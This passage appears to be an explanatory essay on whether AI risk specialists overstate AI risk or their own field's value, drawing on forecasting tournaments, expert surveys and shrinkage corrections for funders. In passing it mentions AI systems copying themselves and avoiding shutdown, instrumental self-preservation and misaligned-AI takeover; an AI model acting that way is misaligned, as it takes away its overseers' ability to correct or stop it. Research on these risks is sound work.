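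Even perfect forecasts of AI risk wouldn't show how much good additional funding would do, because that depends on what the money changes. *Putting political experts to the test* (2010) points out that Tetlock didn't try to judge how well experts predict the effects of public policies. The nearest attempts are eight studies of grants to enrol children in health insurance or reduce childhood obesity, which are among the 49 studies listed by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. Each had four to seven experts, whom the analysts scored on ten seed questions, meaning questions whose answers could be checked. A good score shows that an expert knows the field, but not that they can tell what would have happened without the grant.

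## Do AI risk specialists overstate AI risk, or their own part of the work?

The best-known evidence that AI risk specialists might exaggerate the risk comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, put it at 0.38%. The two groups did about equally well on the tournament's other questions whose answers are now known. There is much less evidence about whether specialists overrate their own kind of AI risk work, such as technical safety or governance.

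### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other global threats. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better.

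The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The experts' AI figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it. In the last two rows, the experts are specialists in the risk being forecast.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
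|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The gap between the groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI. But nuclear specialists' estimates exceeded the superforecasters' by almost the same factor as AI specialists' estimates did, so AI specialists don't look unusually alarmed by that measure.

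By the specialists' figures, AI is 5.5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and by the superforecasters' figures it is 5.1 times as likely, so a funder comparing the size of those two risks would reach nearly the same conclusion from either group. Their disagreement about AI risk matters far more to a funder choosing between AI risk and malaria nets, because the case for malaria nets is the same whichever group is right about AI.

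Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 38 times that. The philosopher Toby Ord is much more worried about both. In *The Precipice* (2020), he guessed that AI was about three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause an existential catastrophe, a category that includes some outcomes short of extinction. The superforecasters' estimates therefore make a stronger case than Ord's for putting AI ahead of biosecurity.

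In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. Own-field bias alone would raise only the estimate for a person's own field, so much of the gap between experts and superforecasters may reflect general pessimism among the experts who took part. Recruitment could have produced that pessimism. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. A funder who relied on pessimistic estimates would still give too much to AI risk compared with malaria, even though general pessimism isn't own-field bias.

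Some evidence also suggests something closer to wishful reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong.

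The extreme long-run forecasts also have an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's opinions is harder to explain away, because the organisers could check it. Specialists could easily make that mistake if nearly all their colleagues are worried. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk, although that skill doesn't make them right about extinction.

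The estimates may also be unreliable. When the Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tiny fraction of that effect would greatly change a figure like 3%. Astral Codex Ten points out that participants also had little reason to choose carefully between 3% and 0.4%, because both estimates would look almost equally accurate if humanity survived to 2100.

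### The first questions with known answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts within their own domain were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

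Experts did better than superforecasters on AI. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
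| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

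Experts therefore expected more change than superforecasters in both subjects, but were closer to the truth only on AI. This fits Tetlock's older finding that specialists overpredict change in their own area. People with that habit will be more accurate when a technology advances quickly than when it stalls, so the AI results don't show that AI specialists have better judgement in general. The unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models alone could also have determined which group was more accurate on all four AI questions.

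Rapid AI progress makes AI risk seem more urgent, whereas cheap clean hydrogen would make climate change easier to solve. So if the climate experts were biased, they may have been overrating their field's solutions rather than the risk from climate change.

A specialist who correctly predicts how fast AI will progress, for example in mathematics, could still overstate the chance that it kills everyone. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The results so far give a funder almost no reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%, over the other.

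But a funder can still gain a lot by asking more people. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a much larger difference than the one between experts and superforecasters. (To avoid a shared bias, the funder should include people from both groups.)

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

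### Do the sceptics just not know the arguments?

Specialists might be more worried because they know arguments that others haven't heard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this idea by surveying 111 people who research or build AI. Respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27, and people in industry 3.57.

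Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the respondents. Their average scores are all consistent with multiples of one-seventh, so those averages probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers had been on the same Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey.

Field argues that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. 63% of respondents either didn't recognise the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goals were, or had only heard of it. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people are also more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. And the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about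 ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could likewise attribute their worry to unfamiliarity.

Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read, which avoids the problem of people choosing what they read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds. The reading took only a few minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, but this is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would be persuaded if they heard the arguments.

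In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. Over eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

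The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation) fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the new public and political attention to AI risk, rather than anything the sceptics had told them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain much of the remaining gap.

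The two groups agreed about more than these numbers suggest. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% to a wider range of disasters, such as a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. They differed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

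The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even learning the answer to this question would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

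Part of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. A generalist can judge these arguments about as well as an AI specialist can. If the gap between the two groups' estimates comes largely from these assumptions, technical expertise is a weaker reason to trust the higher estimate than it first seems.

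The 20% isn't a typical specialist's estimate, because the Institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy paid for the project as well as suggesting participants for the worried side. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% isn't negligible. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that chance would amount to almost 10 million expected deaths, and several sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high. Still, the worried group's estimate was more than 160 times as large, which could easily change a comparison between AI and another cause.

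### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* reported the first results in 2025: experts expected AI to have a major effect on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would happen. The Institute later corrected its description of one question, which had asked panellists to predict other panellists' future opinions. Answers to such questions should be read with caution, because the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament were bad at judging what others thought.

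In May and June 2026, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts on one question, the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

This shows that superforecasters don't simply dismiss harm from AI, but it doesn't show that they have come to agree with specialists about extinction. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold, and the panel's experts are AI experts in general, many of whom don't work on AI risk.

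The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. If the same factor of five applied to extinction, a complete disagreement about the speed of progress could account for most of the eightfold gap in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which may partly explain their low figure. But the worried and sceptical participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* couldn't find any short-run measure of progress that explained much of their disagreement, so speed probably explains only part of the gap.

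### Technical work against governance

A technical researcher and a governance researcher who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% can still disagree about which kind of work should get a foundation's $10 million. No survey seems to have asked specialists how much good extra money would do in their own field and in rival fields, and reported the answers by field.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked something close to this question, but only about technical work. For each of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, they asked experts whether solving it would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The 53 respondents rated only areas they knew well. O'Brien and colleagues had found many of them by inviting people who had written important papers in each area,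 so respondents were often judging work like their own.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and likely to benefit from the money. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. It could be, but the result would look the same if everyone overrated their own area. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check for this. They asked respondents to stick to their own areas, hoping this would at least make the bias similar across areas. If so, the bias would mostly cancel out when a funder ranks one technical area against another, but not when the funder compares technical work with governance, which the survey deliberately left out.

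Some of the experts were candid about the limits of their areas. Those who rated access control, which means restricting who can use a model and how, gave it 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75, which is below neutral, for what $10 million could achieve. Several areas of machine learning theory also scored poorly. A low score for what $10 million can do may reflect modesty, but it can also be an argument for a bigger budget. O'Brien and colleagues recommend programmes of more than $10 million for several of the security areas that scored this way. The individual scores are also unreliable. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, got its perfect 5 for importance from only three people.

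*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on data that could reveal more about own-field bias. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, showing them the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, but they could choose from all 24 when picking the three that worried them most.

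For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own area. If so, all 24 estimates could be too high even if the ranking is right.

One result suggests the opposite, that specialists were less worried about their own risk than other experts were. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th for severity, as judged by people who claimed expertise in that risk, but 8th when all the experts chose their top three risks. However, the two questions may have measured different things, since a risk can be worrying because it is common rather than severe.

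The data are public, so anyone could look for own-field preference without running a new survey. For each risk, they would compare how often people who claimed expertise in it put it in their top three with how often everyone else did. That comparison wouldn't separate bias from knowledge or selection. It would also cover risks rather than kinds of work, and many of the risks need both technical and policy work. Dangerous AI capabilities, which ranked at the top for severity, call for technical tests and for rules about what companies must do with the results.

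*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) did include both kinds of work. Its respondents were attendees at a summit on existential risk, whose organisers asked them to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy came top, along with policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the US. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

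The answers would be good evidence against own-field bias if most of those people were technical researchers, but they are what the bias would predict if most worked on policy or advocacy. The organisers didn't break the answers down by respondents' fields. The question was about additional resources, so respondents may also have thought that technical research is the most important work but already has enough money.

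Shared reading could also have influenced the answers. In the same survey, 73% wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. A critic commented that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that promoted this cause. The survey report's author replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Views on spending also varied with AI timelines. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Two fields could therefore differ because their members disagree about when AGI will arrive, even if neither favours its own work.

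Surveys of effective altruism leaders tend to be even smaller. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* covered funding and hiring needs, but its main sample was 25 people, too few for a useful breakdown by field.

### The nearest thing to an own-field comparison

The survey closest to this question is about research methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and reported the results by field. The sample included 32 technical researchers, 25 governance researchers and 26 "sociotechnical" researchers, who study how AI and society affect each other.

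The respondents rated four risks, including human extinction and the loss of human skills. Researchers in the different fields largely agreed on how serious these were, but governance researchers thought they were more imminent than technical and sociotechnical researchers did. This could reflect an interest in making regulation seem urgent, or governance researchers may think more about the future because laws take years to pass.

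The respondents then rated methods for studying each risk. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others didn't, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious, current risks, sociotechnical researchers, who do the most research with people, rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the others. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, although the governance difference could be due to chance.

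The people who use a method most also valued it most, which looks like a mild preference for their own field. But even technical researchers rated research with people above the automated methods more typical of their field, so they weren't simply defending their own kind of work. The survey was about research with people, however, and may have attracted technical researchers who already liked it.

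Bo and colleagues describe technical researchers as undervaluing research with people, but the same numbers would fit the claim that sociotechnical researchers overvalue it. The team has expertise in such research, so it may have chosen the first description partly out of the same preference for one's own field that it was measuring.

### A survey that would measure it

To measure own-field preference, a survey would have to put the same question about every field to people from every field. It could ask how much good another $10 million would do over two years, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose these were the average answers:

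| Respondents | Technical safety | Governance | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Governance researchers | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Biosecurity researchers | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Technical researchers put technical safety 3 points ahead of governance, and governance researchers put governance 1 point ahead. If both groups favour their own field equally, they do so by 2 points, the average of those figures. Subtracting 2 from the technical researchers' 3 leaves technical safety 1 point ahead. The biosecurity researchers, who have no stake in the choice between the two fields, also put it 1 point ahead.

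The 2 points would still include any effects of special knowledge and selection, as well as bias. To separate these, the researchers could also ask respondents to predict the outcomes of particular grants in each field, such as whether a project will finish or whether a regulator will use its results. If governance specialists predict governance grants more accurately than outsiders do, some of their higher rating may be knowledge. If they are consistently too optimistic about those grants, some of it is probably bias. The survey should also record when people expect AGI, so that the researchers don't mistake a disagreement about timelines for loyalty to a field.

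Sorting people into fields would be awkward because many work in several. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one area. Researchers could instead ask people what share of their working time they spend on each field, or what share of their income comes from it, and test whether their ratings of a field rise with that share.

Biosecurity researchers also want money for their own work, so people with no connection to any of the fields would make better referees, but well-informed outsiders are hard to find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals, and 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way.

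The survey wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose the preference for technical safety over governance has a standard deviation of 2.5 points within each field. About 25 people from each field would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point own-field preference. Detecting a half-point preference would take about 100 from each. Bo and colleagues had enough technical and governance researchers to detect a 1-point preference, but they didn't ask about funding.

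## How much should a funder discount a specialist's claim?

Nobody has measured how much AI risk specialists overrate their own field, but funders still have to decide how much of a specialist's priority claim to believe. The usual statistical correction is to subtract the exaggeration the funder expects, then move the result towards what the funder would have believed without the claim. This second step is called shrinkage, and it should be larger when the claim is less reliable. Shrinkage can matter more than the bias, so funders should worry about specialists' vagueness at least as much as their bias.

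### Deriving the correction

People tend to exaggerate by a multiple ("twice as good"), so logarithms are easier to work with. On a base-10 scale, a field scores 0 if its next dollar does as much good as some benchmark, and 1 if that dollar does 10 times as much. A specialist who doubles every figure adds about 0.3 to each score.

Suppose a specialist's claim is

*c* = *v* + *b* + *e*

where *v* is the field's true marginal value, *b* is bias and *e* is noise. Before hearing the claim, the funder expects *v* to be near 0, give or take some prior variance. The funder also expects a certain amount of bias but isn't sure of it, so bias has a variance too. Noise averages zero.

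Subtracting the expected bias from *c* leaves *v* + *u*, where the error *u* averages zero and has a variance equal to the noise variance plus the bias variance. The funder then multiplies by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The result misses the truth by *w*(*v* + *u*) − *v*. If *v* and *u* are unrelated, the average square of that miss is

(1 − *w*)² × (prior variance) + *w*² × (variance of *u*)

If *w* is too small, the funder throws away real information, and if it is too large, the funder takes errors seriously. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

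*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance + bias variance)

When everything follows a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the same answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the funder's prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the funder expects about 95% of fields to lie between a tenth of the benchmark and ten times it. Field A's specialist makes a large, vague claim, and field B's specialist makes a smaller one with better evidence.

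| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value, as a multiple of the benchmark | 10 | 4 |
| Claim on the log scale | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Expected bias | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Claim minus expected bias | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of bias | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.25/0.59 = 0.42 | 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 |
| Corrected value on the log scale | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Corrected value, as a multiple of the benchmark | 2.0 | 2.6 |

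B's smaller claim ends up with the higher estimate, mostly because the funder corrects for noise. If the funder only subtracted the expected bias, A would still lead by 5.0 to 3.2. If neither specialist were biased and the funder corrected only for noise, B would lead slightly, by 3.3 to 3.2.

Consulting more specialists would help field A. If ten of them gave an average claim of 10, and their noise were independent, A's corrected value would rise to 3.0 and overtake B's. But even a thousand couldn't raise it above 3.3, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

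The ranking also depends on the prior. A would rank first if the prior's standard deviation were above about 0.83, which allows fields to differ from the benchmark by a factor of about 45 in either direction. A funder who believes that a few fields are vastly better than the rest should therefore discount large claims less.

The corrected values of 2.0 and 2.6 are medians. On this scale, the average of an uncertain quantity is higher than its median because the upside is larger than the downside. A's value is more uncertain, so its average is further above its median, and both averages come to about 2.9. A funder who wants to do the most good on average should therefore treat the two fields as tied, although those averages depend on very high values that a bell curve may describe badly.

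### Why the highest claim disappoints even when everyone is honest

A funder who backs whichever field has the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse. They imagined three options, all worth zero, whose estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. According to *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking option has an average estimate of 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten such options, the expected disappointment would be about 1.5.

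The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values differ more, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their original paper put the expected disappointment at 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) raised this to 0.54 after a reader found an error in the simulation. The option with the highest estimate is still the best one 73% of the time in that case, so the estimates are useful for choosing an option, but the highest estimate is a poor guide to how good that option will be.

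Auctions show the same effect with real money. In a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01, though the bidders had no reason to exaggerate the jar's value. When bidders also differ in bias, the winner is likely to be one of the more biased.

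A fixed standard has a similar problem. Suppose a funder backs every proposal that claims to be at least five times as good as the benchmark. Two fields have honest applicants and equally good proposals (with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale), but the noise in applicants' claims is 0.5 in one field and 0.2 in the other. About 16% of proposals in the noisier field would qualify, compared with 10% in the other. The funder would therefore spend more on the noisier field, even though its successful proposals would typically be worth only 3.4 times the benchmark, compared with 6.6 times in the other field.

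If every field's claims are equally noisy and equally biased, the correction lowers the leading claim without changing the ranking. The foundation with $10 million could therefore rank technical safety against governance without the correction, but it would need the correction to decide whether the better of the two beats malaria nets. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, similarly distinguishes identifying the best option from estimating its value.

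The optimizer's curse also affects funders who don't make numerical estimates. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizers Curse Wrong Way Reductions* (2019) points out that an informal comparison of charities still involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to philanthropy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply several rough guesses and give to whichever charity gets the highest result. These donors often argue that their estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate still needs a large correction if it is far above what the donor had reason to expect.

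One example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate handled such comparisons by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars each, to every beer's real ones. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky also objected to people multiplying their estimate by 10% or 20% when they sense it is too optimistic. A flat discount ignores how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. In the example with fields A and B, halving both claims would leave A ahead by 5 to 2, whereas the full correction cuts A's claim by 80% and B's by about a third, putting B ahead.

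The most contentious part of Karnofsky's argument concerned enormous claims. He considered an action with a claimed value of *X*, where the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of *X*. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). That is about 0.1 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100, so more extravagant claims end up with lower corrected values. This would greatly weaken the argument that preventing extinction must come first because the stakes are so large.

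The result depends on how errors grow with the size of the claim. On the log scale used for fields A and B, a larger claim raises the corrected value unless it is also noisier. Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky that neither a bell curve nor its logarithmic version is right for such extreme cases. Ord, speaking for Giving What We Can, otherwise agreed that estimates need adjusting and said the group already did this informally. Ord thought Karnofsky had conflated the question of whether to maximise expected value with the question of how to calculate it.

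Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post years before he ran Anthropic, thought the disagreement went deeper. He thought explicit calculations were usually too hard to do well, and that the formula was more useful for showing that raw estimates mislead than for producing better ones. Karnofsky agreed. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the best causes may be many times better than the rest and that intuition often misses differences that large. Jonah S. expected numerical models to be useful for comparing work on global catastrophic risks with international aid. Amodei doubted that a funder would ever have to choose between the two in practice, but Coefficient Giving now does so every year.

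A third commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior matters. Barry took an estimate that some charities save a life for $100 and assumed that this was in the best 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one then needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of 10, it needs about $260. (Barry later noted that the $100 itself also needed correcting.)

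Amodei's use of the formula seems safer for AI risk, where every input is a guess. A funder can try several plausible priors and noise levels and check whether the ranking stays the same. The ranking of fields A and B changes, so the funder has reason to look for better evidence about A before rejecting it.

### When a discount changes the budget

In the toy model from the first section, where returns are logarithmic, a funder does best by dividing the budget in proportion to the size of each problem. Suppose one funder pays for all the work in three fields whose problems are equally large. Each field should get a third of the budget. If specialists in all three claimed their problem was three times its true size, each field would still get a third, so discounting all their claims equally would change nothing.

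If only one field's specialists exaggerate, the split between fields changes. The last column of this table gives the resulting loss as a share of the budget. A funder that lost that share and divided the rest equally would do as much good as one that spent the full budget using the changed split.

| One field overstates its value by a factor of | Its share of the budget | Equivalent waste |
|---|---|---|
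| 1 (no exaggeration) | 33% | none |
| 1.5 | 43% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 60% | 13% |
| 10 | 83% | 46% |

Tripling the claim raises the field's share from 33% to 60% and cuts the other two to 20% each. But the loss is smaller than you would expect from the change in shares, because the favoured field still does some good with the extra money. A funder can therefore tolerate modest differences in exaggeration between fields, and should concentrate on finding any field whose specialists exaggerate far more than the others.

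A small funder such as the foundation should put its whole $10 million into the field where the next dollar does the most good, because that sum would barely change the total spent on AI risk. If two fields were nearly equal, a slight exaggeration could redirect all of it, but the money would do almost as much good in the wrong field.

Exaggeration shared by all AI risk specialists is a problem when AI competes with other causes. Suppose global health is as valuable as the three AI fields combined, so each side should get half the money. If all the AI specialists triple their claims and the global health specialists are honest, global health's share falls to a quarter. A flat discount on AI specialists' claims would correct this, but it wouldn't help a funder choose between technical safety and governance.

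### Discounts set from records

Governments have a similar problem with people who promote roads and railways, and they have enough finished projects to measure how far the forecasts were off. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British manual for judging spending proposals, requires officials to allow for "optimism bias" by raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits. They should base the adjustment on how wrong their organisation's past forecasts were, or on standard figures if it has no records.

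The standard figures come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. In HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, the starting upward adjustment to capital costs is 24% for ordinary buildings, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects, which include leading-edge technology. Officials would therefore treat an unusual bridge with an estimated cost of £100 million as if it cost £166 million. They can reduce the adjustment if they deal with specific risks. In a worked example in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, officials spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This reduces the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million, falls to £146 million.

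Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, developed a more detailed version called reference class forecasting, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster looks at how similar projects turned out instead of asking what might go wrong with this one. The method works whether past promoters were sincerely optimistic or lying, so nobody has to judge the current promoter's motives. That would suit a funder who can't tell why a specialist's claim is high.

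The errors in these records are large. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) collected data on 2,062 public projects. On average, rail projects cost 40% more than forecast and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Planners therefore seem to have overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of about 2.1 (1.40 / 0.66). The errors mostly made projects look better than they were, so they would not cancel out across many projects as random errors partly would.

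Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that some of this could come from honest estimates. If governments build only the projects that look best on paper, those projects will disappoint on average, as the optimiser's curse predicts. A government that chooses its next projects the same way can still discount by the average error, whatever the cause. But that discount would be too large for a project that wasn't selected for its high estimate.

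Some evidence suggests that the adjustments work. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that, once planners had added the adjustments and contingency money, rail cost estimates rose by only 7% on average as projects progressed. But the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries warned that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). That worry is reasonable when one percentage covers both careful and careless estimates, and a funder who applied a single discount to every specialist would have the same problem.

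### Why AI risk has no such record

A useful reference class needs about 20 to 30 similar finished projects, according to *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which Oxford Global Projects prepared for the Department for Transport. The report used cost data for 355 rail projects and 977 road projects. Even so, it found an average cost overrun of 30% for rail, while Flyvbjerg and Bester found 40%. The report excluded the most extreme 5% of projects at each end, which probably explains some of the gap.

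There aren't 20 finished fields of AI risk work whose results a funder could compare with what their specialists promised. Nobody can observe how much a field reduced the chance of a catastrophe, either. If no catastrophe happens, the field may have prevented one, or there may have been little danger.

Even for ordinary public projects, benefits have been harder to record than costs. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a standard discount for benefits, and a priority claim is mainly about benefits. When such data is missing, the Treasury advises asking how far the benefits could fall short before the project stopped being worthwhile, and how likely that is. A funder could do the same with a priority claim. If technical safety would still rank above governance after its estimated benefits were cut by 80%, the funder doesn't need to know exactly how biased the technical researchers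 are.

Records of smaller claims would also help. A foundation could write down what each applicant promises to finish and by when, then compare the promises with the results a few years later. Companies that run many experiments already learn from their records this way. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, used data to set the priors for experiments at Meta, and reduced the tendency to overestimate the ones that looked successful. A foundation's records would show which specialists make vague or inflated promises about projects. But a researcher who always delivers on time could still overrate the importance of the whole field.

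In the meantime, a funder has to guess. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists' estimate of extinction risk was 7.9 times as high as the superforecasters', a gap of 0.9 on a base-10 log scale. Suppose the funder thinks specialists' error could account for any share of this gap, from none to all, with every share equally likely. The expected bias is then 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the funder would divide the specialists' figure by about 2.8 before shrinking it. This method is crude, and it applies only to comparisons between AI risk and other causes.

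### How discounting can go wrong

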